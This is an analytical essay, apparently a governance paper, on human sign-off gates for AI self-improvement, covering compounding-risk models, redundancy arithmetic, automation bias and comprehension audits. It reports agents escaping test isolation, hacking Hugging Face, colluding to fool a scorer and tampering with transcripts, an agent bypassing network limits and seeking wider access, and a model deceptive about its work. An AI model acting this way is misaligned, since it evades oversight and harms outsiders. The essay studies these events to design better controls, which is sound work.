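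Delay alone slightly raises the risk in this model, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. It lowers the overall risk only if people use the time for safety research, which reduces both hazards for every later model. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause just after AI has fully automated software engineering adds very little risk, while the safety research done during the pause lowers the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 40%. Gan took both percentages from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the productivity of safety research to match them, so they are not findings.

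The argument gives Anthropic's exemption for safety work a stronger purpose than convenience. A company that let B do safety research during the wait could learn how to protect C, while one that left B idle and kept A on capability research would mostly accumulate results for a larger jump in capability. But adding computing power has diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, raising safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 55% makes that research only about 2.2 times as productive.

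Longer restrictions make the same risk larger. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of computing power unused, as "dry tinder" that would allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. It also notes that companies under a temporary pause might prepare training data for later. The launch gate offers some protection against a sudden jump, because the authorizer can see how much computing power and how many new methods a proposed run would use. She can approve a smaller run first and ask for its results before allowing the full one.

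### Can delay stop improvements from compounding?

Counting generations doesn't show whether each improvement leads to a larger one or gradually fades. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the difference with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

The recursive gain, *a*, measures how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Operational closure, *χ*, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment and reaches a successor. The last quantity, *σ*, measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.8 and *σ* is 2, then *R* is 1.2, and a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If *χ* falls to 0.6, *R* falls to 0.9, and the improvement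 fades.

The delay, *τ*, is the time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity. It does not appear in the formula for *R*, so a longer delay cannot turn a cycle that amplifies improvements into one that damps them. It can only slow the amplification. When research is very fast compared with the delay, the growth rate of an improvement approaches

ln *R* / *τ*

which means that the improvement multiplies by *R* once every *τ*. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year. Adding 14 days would lower this limiting rate by 7%, and adding 90 days would lower it by a third. If the delay were only 20 days, another 90 would lower the rate by more than 80%. When research is slow, the delay hardly affects the growth rate, because the research itself takes up most of the time.

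A human gate would affect two quantities in the model, though the model has no separate term for it. A waiting period lengthens *τ*, and a refusal lowers *χ* because the improvement never reaches the models that do research. Refusals would have to block more than a sixth of the gain to bring *R* from 1.2 to below 1, and more than two-thirds if *R* were 3. An authorizer who approves every model after two weeks does not change *R*. Burtsev notes that *χ* can be high even with substantial human participation, if people evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently.

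A waiting period is closer to the small share of neutrons that a nuclear reactor's fuel releases seconds late. These slow the chain reaction enough for operators to control it, but they don't stop it, and operators still have to move the control rods. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod because it keeps the loop from accelerating out of control. A refusal at the promotion gate is more like a control rod, which absorbs neutrons so that fewer of them cause further fissions. In Burtsev's terms, the rod lowers *R*, and pushing it in far enough shuts the reactor down.

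A fixed delay does not guarantee time to react between two levels of capability. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, AI goes from an illustrative threshold for human-level general intelligence to one for superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay. Without any feedback from AI to research, the same transition takes 72 years. These figures are demonstrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has directly measured the recursive gain or how fast research is getting harder. They still suggest that someone needs the power to extend a waiting period.

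In Burtsev's model, one company's gate may also not be enough to stop improvements from compounding, because companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, so an improvement at one can raise productivity at another. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.8 on their own and pass improvements to each other at a rate of 0.3. Improvements would fade inside either company alone, but the pair has a combined *R* of 1.1, so they compound. An authorizer at one company could refuse enough models to keep that company's own *R* below 1 while the industry as a whole still accelerates.

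## How many gates are needed, and where should they stand?

Refusals do more than delays to stop improvements from compounding, but an authorizer can refuse only what is submitted to her. The position of a gate determines what she is asked to approve and how much she knows about it when the request reaches her.

### One gate or two?

At a launch gate, nobody knows what the run will produce. The authorizer has a plan, the results of some small experiments and the record of the model that training will start from. Refusing at this point wastes little, because the computing power hasn't been used yet. It also prevents both misbehavior by the model during training and theft of the model, because the model is never created.

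With only a launch gate, a human would still have to approve every cycle, since model B couldn't train its successor, C, without authorization. But B would start doing research as soon as its own training ended, regardless of how it had turned out. The authorizer would next receive a proposal for C from a model that nobody had reviewed.

With only a promotion gate, she would have test results for B itself, but tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new evaluations from them. When it replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed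 to be low severity. Because tests can miss problems, a promotion should start with a few users and be easy to reverse.

A promotion gate by itself also doesn't limit the number of attempts. If tests miss a bad model one time in five, and A's agents may train as many candidates as they like, a bad one will probably get through eventually. With five bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 20, it is 99%. These figures are too high, because candidates from the same research group would share many flaws. The problem can arise without bad intentions, such as when engineers keep retraining a model until it passes. A launch gate limits the attempts, as long as each proposal lists the earlier candidates that failed.

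Having both gates also lets the authorizer compare the result with a prediction. If the company predicted in its launch plan that B would solve 5% more research tasks than A, and B solves 30% more, the company understands its training less well than it thought. That is a reason to hold B back even if it passes every safety test. A promotion gate alone would not require anyone to write down a prediction before training.

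But neither gate covers the weeks between launch and promotion, when a model is already acting in training tasks and tests. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened during that period.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its technical report. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

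The behaviour first appeared in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company began training several research models in May and June, and that many of the training tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate with each other. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not see its significance at the time.

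On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal software service. The on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the holes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

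*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account, based on six days at OpenAI for METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

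Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious. OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but none on these evaluations. It estimates its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

A launch authorizer would have seen the plans for these models in May or June. The plans would presumably have stated that most agents had no internet access, and she would have had little reason to doubt it. A promotion authorizer would have seen nothing yet, because OpenAI was still testing the prototype. The two-gate rule requires no signature for tests, so OpenAI could have followed it and still had the incident.

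One decision, the restart on 7 July, did come at a useful moment, because responders knew by then that agents had seized an internal service. But they didn't appreciate what the other team had seen in May, so a person asked to authorize the restart might well have approved it. A gate there would have helped only if the authorizer had been required to ask other teams what they knew before deciding. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

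### The outside chatbot on 20 September

The second incident was much smaller. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that was given the task, during a training run, of finding information about the author of a blog post. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France to confirm that it was answering, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

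This incident is a harder test for the launch gate than the July one, because OpenAI already had a safety case for the run. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring produced an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

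An authorizer could have read that safety case closely and found nothing wrong, because the error was in the network and only someone who attacked the network would have discovered it. OpenAI has since made such attacks routine. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that OpenAI's strongest models, when set to attack the company's defences, had found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

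Other developers have had similar trouble. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring that protects the public versions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. This count doesn't measure how often agents behave well, but 44 incidents are too many to treat the two at OpenAI as freak events.

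### Four more decisions that could need a signature

The most obvious addition is an access gate, where someone authorizes the tools and networks that a model may use during training and testing. OpenAI introduced something like it after July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company suspended research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, built a more restricted way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. Under that policy, someone would have to justify any exception.

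An access authorizer knows less about the finished model than a promotion authorizer does, but she can know a lot about the environment, including whether a separate team has tried to break out of it, whether the monitors are on, and what a stop command would stop. Refusing access protects outsiders while the model may not have finished its safety training. She should approve types of work rather than individual agents, because the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents.

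The approver also has to set limits. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents were deliberately given live internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could and couldn't use it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and the institute named the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause. The institute, not OpenAI, ran the test, so an access rule that covers only the developer's own servers would miss cases like it.

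A second possible addition is to require a person's signature for changes to the reward or the training data. If A's agents can rewrite the scoring halfway through a run, the company gets a different model from the one the authorizer approved. Clymer and colleagues also warn that agents with misaligned goals might fill artificial training data with dangerous knowledge or with their own goals.

However, the two incidents are weak evidence for this gate. In the training that led to the July break-in, some tasks rewarded agents for getting results by improper means. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original and received a high reward. During one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside the task. But no one had changed the reward to encourage this, so an authorizer would have had no change to review. In September, the reward already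 penalized the behaviour.

Launch approval would be more useful if it lapsed when someone changed the reward or data beyond the approved plan, or when the model's behaviour crossed a limit during training. OpenAI plans limits of this kind, with different thresholds for containing a model immediately, correcting the problem during training, and correcting it before the next run. Evidence that a model has crossed a limit should often be available, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

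Major scaffold changes are a third candidate for a gate, because agents can improve by rewriting the software around them. The July incident is another reason to watch scaffolds. Afterwards, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't show which part of the package made the difference. Still, it means that moving a model from a product into a bare research scaffold can be dangerous even if the model gains no new abilities. An authorizer who required new approval only when test scores rose would miss such a change.

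OpenAI had a sensible reason to test the models without safeguards, which would have hidden what the models could do. A developer can keep such tests and compensate with tighter access and closer monitoring. Existing rules mostly require paperwork for scaffold changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A revised report is useful evidence, but work can continue while someone writes it.

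The last candidate for a gate is external release, when the authorizer has more evidence than at any earlier point. But a refusal there protects only the public, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes adds that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so refusing release did not end development from that model. OpenAI's governance framework also focuses on release, applying its risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

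Here is how the six possible gates would have fared in the two incidents:

| Gate | July break-in | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Before the training runs, when the authorizer had little reason to doubt the isolation | Before the run, with a safety case that rested on a false assumption |
| Access to tools and networks | At the restart on 7 July, just after agents had seized an internal service | Before the run; an attack on the network might have exposed the gap |
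| Reward or data change | No known change to review | No known change to review |
| Major scaffold change | Before the evaluation, if removing safeguards counts as a change | No known change to review |
| Promotion | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
| External release | Never reached, because OpenAI planned no release | Not yet reached |

The access gate is the only one that would have given someone a decision to make in both cases, with relevant evidence either in hand or easy to get. This judgement is made in hindsight and concerns one company's security failures, so it doesn't show that access is the most important gate for controlling self-improvement. An access gate without a promotion gate would let a well-contained model design its successor without anyone's approval.

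### What does another signature add?

Suppose that each gate misses a bad case with probability 0.2, and that the misses are independent. Two gates both miss it with probability 0.2², or 4%, and three all miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under these assumptions, adding a third gate cuts the chance of missing a bad case by four-fifths, which gives a company a strong reason to add it.

Now suppose that half of all misses have a cause that affects every gate at once. This cause defeats all the gates in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of bad cases. Each gate also misses another 10% for reasons of its own, and all *k* gates do so together with probability 0.1ᵏ. The chance that a bad case gets past every gate is then approximately

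0.5*p* + (0.5*p*)ᵏ

The formula gives 11% for two gates and 10.1% for three. It is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two kinds of miss, but correcting for that barely changes the result. The figure never falls below 10%, however many gates the company adds.

The same calculation with other shares gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | One gate | Two gates | Three gates |
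|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| One tenth | 20% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Half | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
| Nine tenths | 20% | 18% | 18% |

If half the misses have a common cause, adding a third gate lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point. Keeping two gates but reducing the share of misses with a common cause to a tenth lowers it by almost six points. Nobody has measured these rates for AI approvals, so the numbers are useful only for comparing the two strategies. Over most of the range, though, giving the second authorizer different evidence helps much more than adding a third authorizer who reads what the first two read.

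The calculation also assumes that every bad case reaches every gate. The July evaluation would have reached neither the promotion gate nor the release gate, so making those gates stricter would not have helped.

Extra gates also block safe runs. If each authorizer wrongly refuses a safe run 5% of the time, two gates block about 10% of safe runs and three block about 14%. A company can accept that increase if the third gate catches many more unsafe runs, but it isn't worthwhile if the share caught rises by less than one percentage point.

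### How shared evidence leads to shared misses

Three people who read the same document don't make independent mistakes about it. A more careful or expert reader may spot a flaw in the argument that the others miss, but if the document leaves out a fact or reports a false one, all three start from the same error. Ten signers of the September safety case, for example, wouldn't have found the gap in the network by reading it.

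AI-led research makes this more likely, because the same model can supply the evidence at every stage. Suppose A's agents write the proposal for B, run the tests on B and summarize the results for the promotion authorizer. If A tends to miss some kind of failure, the proposal, the tests and the summary may all omit it. The company has two signatures, but both depend on the risks A identified.

The common share of misses would be higher still if a model deliberately misled people. Clymer and colleagues describe how agents might falsify the results of important safety experiments, or how a model that judges other models might fail to report harmful behaviour. In the table's terms, the common share could approach nine tenths, and extra signatures would then add almost no protection.

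A mild version of this problem occurred in the July investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also depended on OpenAI for the data. An independent reviewer who relies on the developer's records and the same kind of AI tools is therefore less independent than she appears. Here, the investigators could check some claims against a separate record of the same events, an archive of the messages that agents had exchanged.

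Each gate might rely on quite different evidence. The launch authorizer would read the plan and logs of how the previous model behaved in training. The access authorizer would get a report from a team that attacked the sandbox using methods it chose itself. The promotion authorizer would get results from tests that neither A nor the group that trained B designed, and she would check a sample of the raw records herself. Some common causes of failure would remain, such as a company-wide belief that a certain kind of failure can't happen.

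### Sagan's case against more safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards can make a nuclear site less secure, for three reasons. An added guard may be a thief or introduce another way for the whole system to fail. Guards who know that others are on watch may watch less carefully. And managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Adding up the safeguards as if each left the others unchanged overlooks all three effects.

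Events at OpenAI closely fit the first of these reasons. OpenAI had installed a software service partly as a safeguard, so that agents could get the software they needed without contacting public sites directly, and that service became the agents' main way onto the internet. Each human gate could create a similar weakness, because it needs staff with access to sensitive systems, as well as software to record and enforce their decisions. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI doesn't report that they tried to start a training run, but agents with such access might be able to defeat a gate whose software runs on the same machines.

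The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that staff were careless because they trusted colleagues to catch a problem. But in September they expected an automatic stop and were unsure what to do when it failed, which suggests that a backup can leave people less ready to act on their own judgement.

The July tests are consistent with the third. OpenAI switched off safeguards inside a sandbox that it had tested and trusted, although it would have wanted to measure the models' full abilities in any case. It doesn't take much extra risk to cancel out a gate's benefit. Suppose a company with one gate considers 100 dangerous runs and misses 20% of them, so 20 get through. If it adds a second gate that lowers the miss rate to 11%, and then feels safe enough to propose 200 such runs, 22 get through.

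Gates that rely on different evidence avoid part of the problem Sagan raises. After July, OpenAI concluded that security controls should be "independent of one another", so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It applied this principle after the September incident by adding blocks at two independent layers. The same reasoning applies to people, since an authorizer who has seen an attack on the sandbox can catch an error in a safety case that persuaded everyone else.

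Giving each gate different evidence only partly addresses the first of Sagan's reasons, because each gate still adds people and software that can fail. It doesn't address the other two. Two authorizers can each assume that the other will find the problem, even if they read different reports. A company can make this less likely by giving each authorizer a question that nobody else answers, such as whether the agents can get out. To avoid taking bigger risks because it has more gates, the company would need to limit the number or size of dangerous runs, however many people sign.

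This suggests three gates for controlling self-improvement: launch, access and promotion. A major change to the reward or data would send a run back to the launch authorizer, and a major scaffold change would require new tests and a new decision about access or promotion, so neither needs another permanent signatory. External release can keep its own process for protecting the public. Even with these gates, a company could repeat the September incident if the access authorizer accepted a written assurance that the agents were offline, instead of requiring the results of a recent, serious attempt to break out of the agents' environment.

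## Does a named person's signature amount to a real check?

If an access authorizer accepts a written assurance that the agents are offline, she has signed for the run without checking it. Her signature is a check only if she would have refused had the agents been able to reach a network. For any authorization to work as a check, the authorizer has to be more likely to refuse a bad request than a good one, and that depends on what she understands about the request.

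At the launch gate, the signer should be able to explain, without help, how the run differs from the last one, what the company expects the new model to be able to do, how staff tested the agents' confinement, and what result would make her stop the run. At the promotion gate, she should know who designed the tests, which ones the model failed, which ones the team left out, and how far the results differed from the launch prediction. She doesn't have to know why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody fully does. But if she can't answer these questions, she will recognize a bad request only by luck. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written work "meaningless" if the approver doesn't understand it.

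### When AI writes the code, runs the tests and drafts the summary

If A's agents have done all the work on the proposal for B, as the rule allows, the researchers who set them to work may not understand it much better than the authorizer does. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, writes that he barely looks at raw code and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

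These remarks don't show how common the problem is, and neither do the companies' published figures. Anthropic and OpenAI report how much work AI does, but not whether staff understand that work. The closest figure is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but a person may intervene without understanding the work, for example because a program crashed.

An authorizer who relies on A's summary is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured this bias. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to watch gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be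 wrong but the instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times.

The students knew that the aid made mistakes and still didn't check its advice. They guessed that it was right 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain why they didn't check. Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because it helped them with ordinary events. A good AI summary could likewise improve most of an authorizer's decisions while making her worse at catching the rare bad case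 that the gate exists for. The students had only seconds to react, though, while an authorizer can take days.

Letting AI do a piece of work can also leave people knowing less about it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who used AI weren't significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. AI use impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

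*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that right after a programming session, 22 of the 26 participants who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used AI. Two days later, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall any line of their own work, compared with one of the 26 who had worked without it.

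Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while learning did better on a later test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such experiments, suggests that the results differ because of how people used the AI. Those who asked it for explanations or hints tended to keep what they learned, while those who had it produce the answer tended to learn less. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may arise because more diligent people asked more questions. Still, an authorizer would probably do better to question an AI about a proposal than to ask it for a verdict.

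She could also look at the raw results before reading A's account of them. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the automated monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions when it also received the agent's messages and tool output.

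### When the reviewer depends on the author

A company short of human reviewers might ask another copy of A to check what A's agents wrote. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, show how such a review can stop filtering anything. They studied models that write programs and then train on the programs that pass review. For a given task, let *p(c)* be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and let *r(c)* be the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

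*q(c)* = *p(c)* × *r(c)* / *Z*

where *Z* is the overall share that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability, *r(c)* equals *Z*, the two cancel, and *q(c)* is just *p(c)*. Training on the accepted programs is then the same as training with no review at all.

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the faulty ones raises the correct share of accepted programs to 93%. A reviewer that rejects half of each leaves the share at 60%. The same arithmetic applies to a human authorizer. A company can't show that its authorization step works by counting refusals, because the authorizer might be refusing good and bad requests at the same rate.

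The theorem describes what happens once a reviewer no longer distinguishes good work from bad, but not how often that happens. In the clearest experiment, a model scored its own programs and trained on the top-scoring quarter. Over several rounds, its scores rose while its programs got worse. After five rounds with one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review ran, about the same as the 33.4% with no review. When programs had to compile before the model could train on them, 89.8% ran.

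But the experiments don't show that outside review is better overall. Every model ended below its starting score under every kind of review, and self-review gave three of the four models their best final score on one of the main programming benchmarks. The models were small, with at most seven billion weights. The "human-style" reviews were automatic checks, such as whether a program compiled, so the study can't show whether people review better than AI.

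Song and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. An AI reviewer whose judgements stay close to a human reviewer's selects nearly the same programs. If the human would accept at least half of the output, and the AI's probability of accepting any program never differs from the human's by more than five percentage points, then the share of any kind of program among those accepted differs by at most ten points between the two reviewers. A company could therefore let AI do much of the reviewing, but people would have to keep judging a sample themselves to check whether the AI still agreed with them. If the authorizer merely follows A's recommendations, she will miss whatever A misses.

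### How often people just click yes

Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

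A test with 1,053 paid participants provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 participants (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

If users are as inattentive as these testers, their approval provides very little protection. If one command in 100 is dangerous and such users approve 97% of the harmless ones, dangerous commands make up 0.9% of what they approve, compared with 1% without any review.

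The figure in real use could be better, because the testers had little to lose in an artificial environment rather than their own projects, and because Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human approval with its own monitor. But real users also avoid approval requests when they can, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Users reject far more often when Claude Code asks a bigger question. When it presents a plan before starting work, they turn it down 39% of the time. Many of these users probably just wanted something else, but their refusals show that people engage with a question about what to do. Deciding on a launch is more like reviewing a plan than answering a permission prompt, provided the authorizer gets few such decisions.

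Anthropic's test strongly supports using a monitor in place of a person to approve individual commands. It gives weaker support for replacing the authorizer, because the monitor largely judges whether an action is dangerous and fits what the user asked for, while an authorizer has to decide what the company should ask for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

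### Review in open-source AI projects

Code review demands more than a permission prompt, because the reviewer is supposed to read a change and comment on it. Bodkin and colleagues examined whether reviewers still do this in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes involved AI, and the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

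| Type of change | Share a person reviewed, early 2024 | Share a person reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| Accounts that submit in bulk | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Outside the bulk accounts, people still review most changes, but they comment much less per line, partly because the changes have grown. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use became about 65% longer, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1.

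The comparison between AI and human code is less reliable. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the "no detected AI use" row certainly includes some AI-written code. The gap in review rates between that row and the AI row also disappears when projects with more contributors, rather than those with more changes, get more weight. Bodkin and colleagues identified the bulk accounts by volume, not by AI use. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed about 40% of those accounts' changes. Comments also don't measure understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. Frontier companies may review their own code quite differently.

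### Examining people instead of code

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test directly whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors would question them, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate about a thesis. Ideally the auditors would be embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

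The auditors first choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. They choose some because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers comment less, and others at random to follow trends. They study the code, the results and the records of past decisions before they tell the team anything. The team then gets too little notice to cram.

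The meeting lasts about ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up when an answer sounds rehearsed. They grade what the team understood when it accepted the work, not what it has learned since. How much the team must know depends on the subject:

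| Required understanding | What it covers | A question about the proposal to train B |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, how the team reached its decisions | What happens to the scoring if a task crashes halfway? |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Which small experiments support the new data mix, and did any contradict it? |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | Why does the model make this kind of mistake? ("Nobody knows yet" is acceptable.) |

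At least one contributor must be able to answer on each important point. The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its right to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a failure, since that would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

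A fictional example in the proposal closely resembles a promotion gate. A team has built software, about 70% of it AI-written, that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best checkpoint to other teams. The team's lead explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead wrongly says that the software excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished model could rank first. Nobody knows whether this has already happened. The team fails the audit even though a person had reviewed every change to the software and the record of signatures looked perfect.

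Random audits detect a general loss of understanding better than they catch a particular bad case. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

Nine random audits have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of contributions would fail, but reaching that chance takes 45 audits if only 5% would. An authorizer who is about to launch B can't wait for 45 audits, and those audits might not cover anything that goes into B. To inform her decision, auditors should examine the riskiest changes in the proposal itself.

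No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about 1,000 hours over three months, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. They concede that the grading rules are immature and that a pilot in which everyone passes could mean that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance. Auditors who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to fail anyone.

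The proposal complicates the two-gate rule because Bodkin and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect of a contribution, and a training run combines many contributions. If they are right, no authorizer can understand everything she signs. She can still know who can explain each important part, and have those people explain the riskiest parts to her without AI help. Auditors could then question her about the decision itself, including what evidence would have made her refuse.

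### Sign-off in surgery and software

Medicine and software engineering have used compulsory checks to prevent mistakes for longer than AI companies have. The best-known success is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

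*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results for 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a checklist and 3,955 patients after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The teams also gave all six of the study's basic safety measures to more patients, 57% compared with 34% before.

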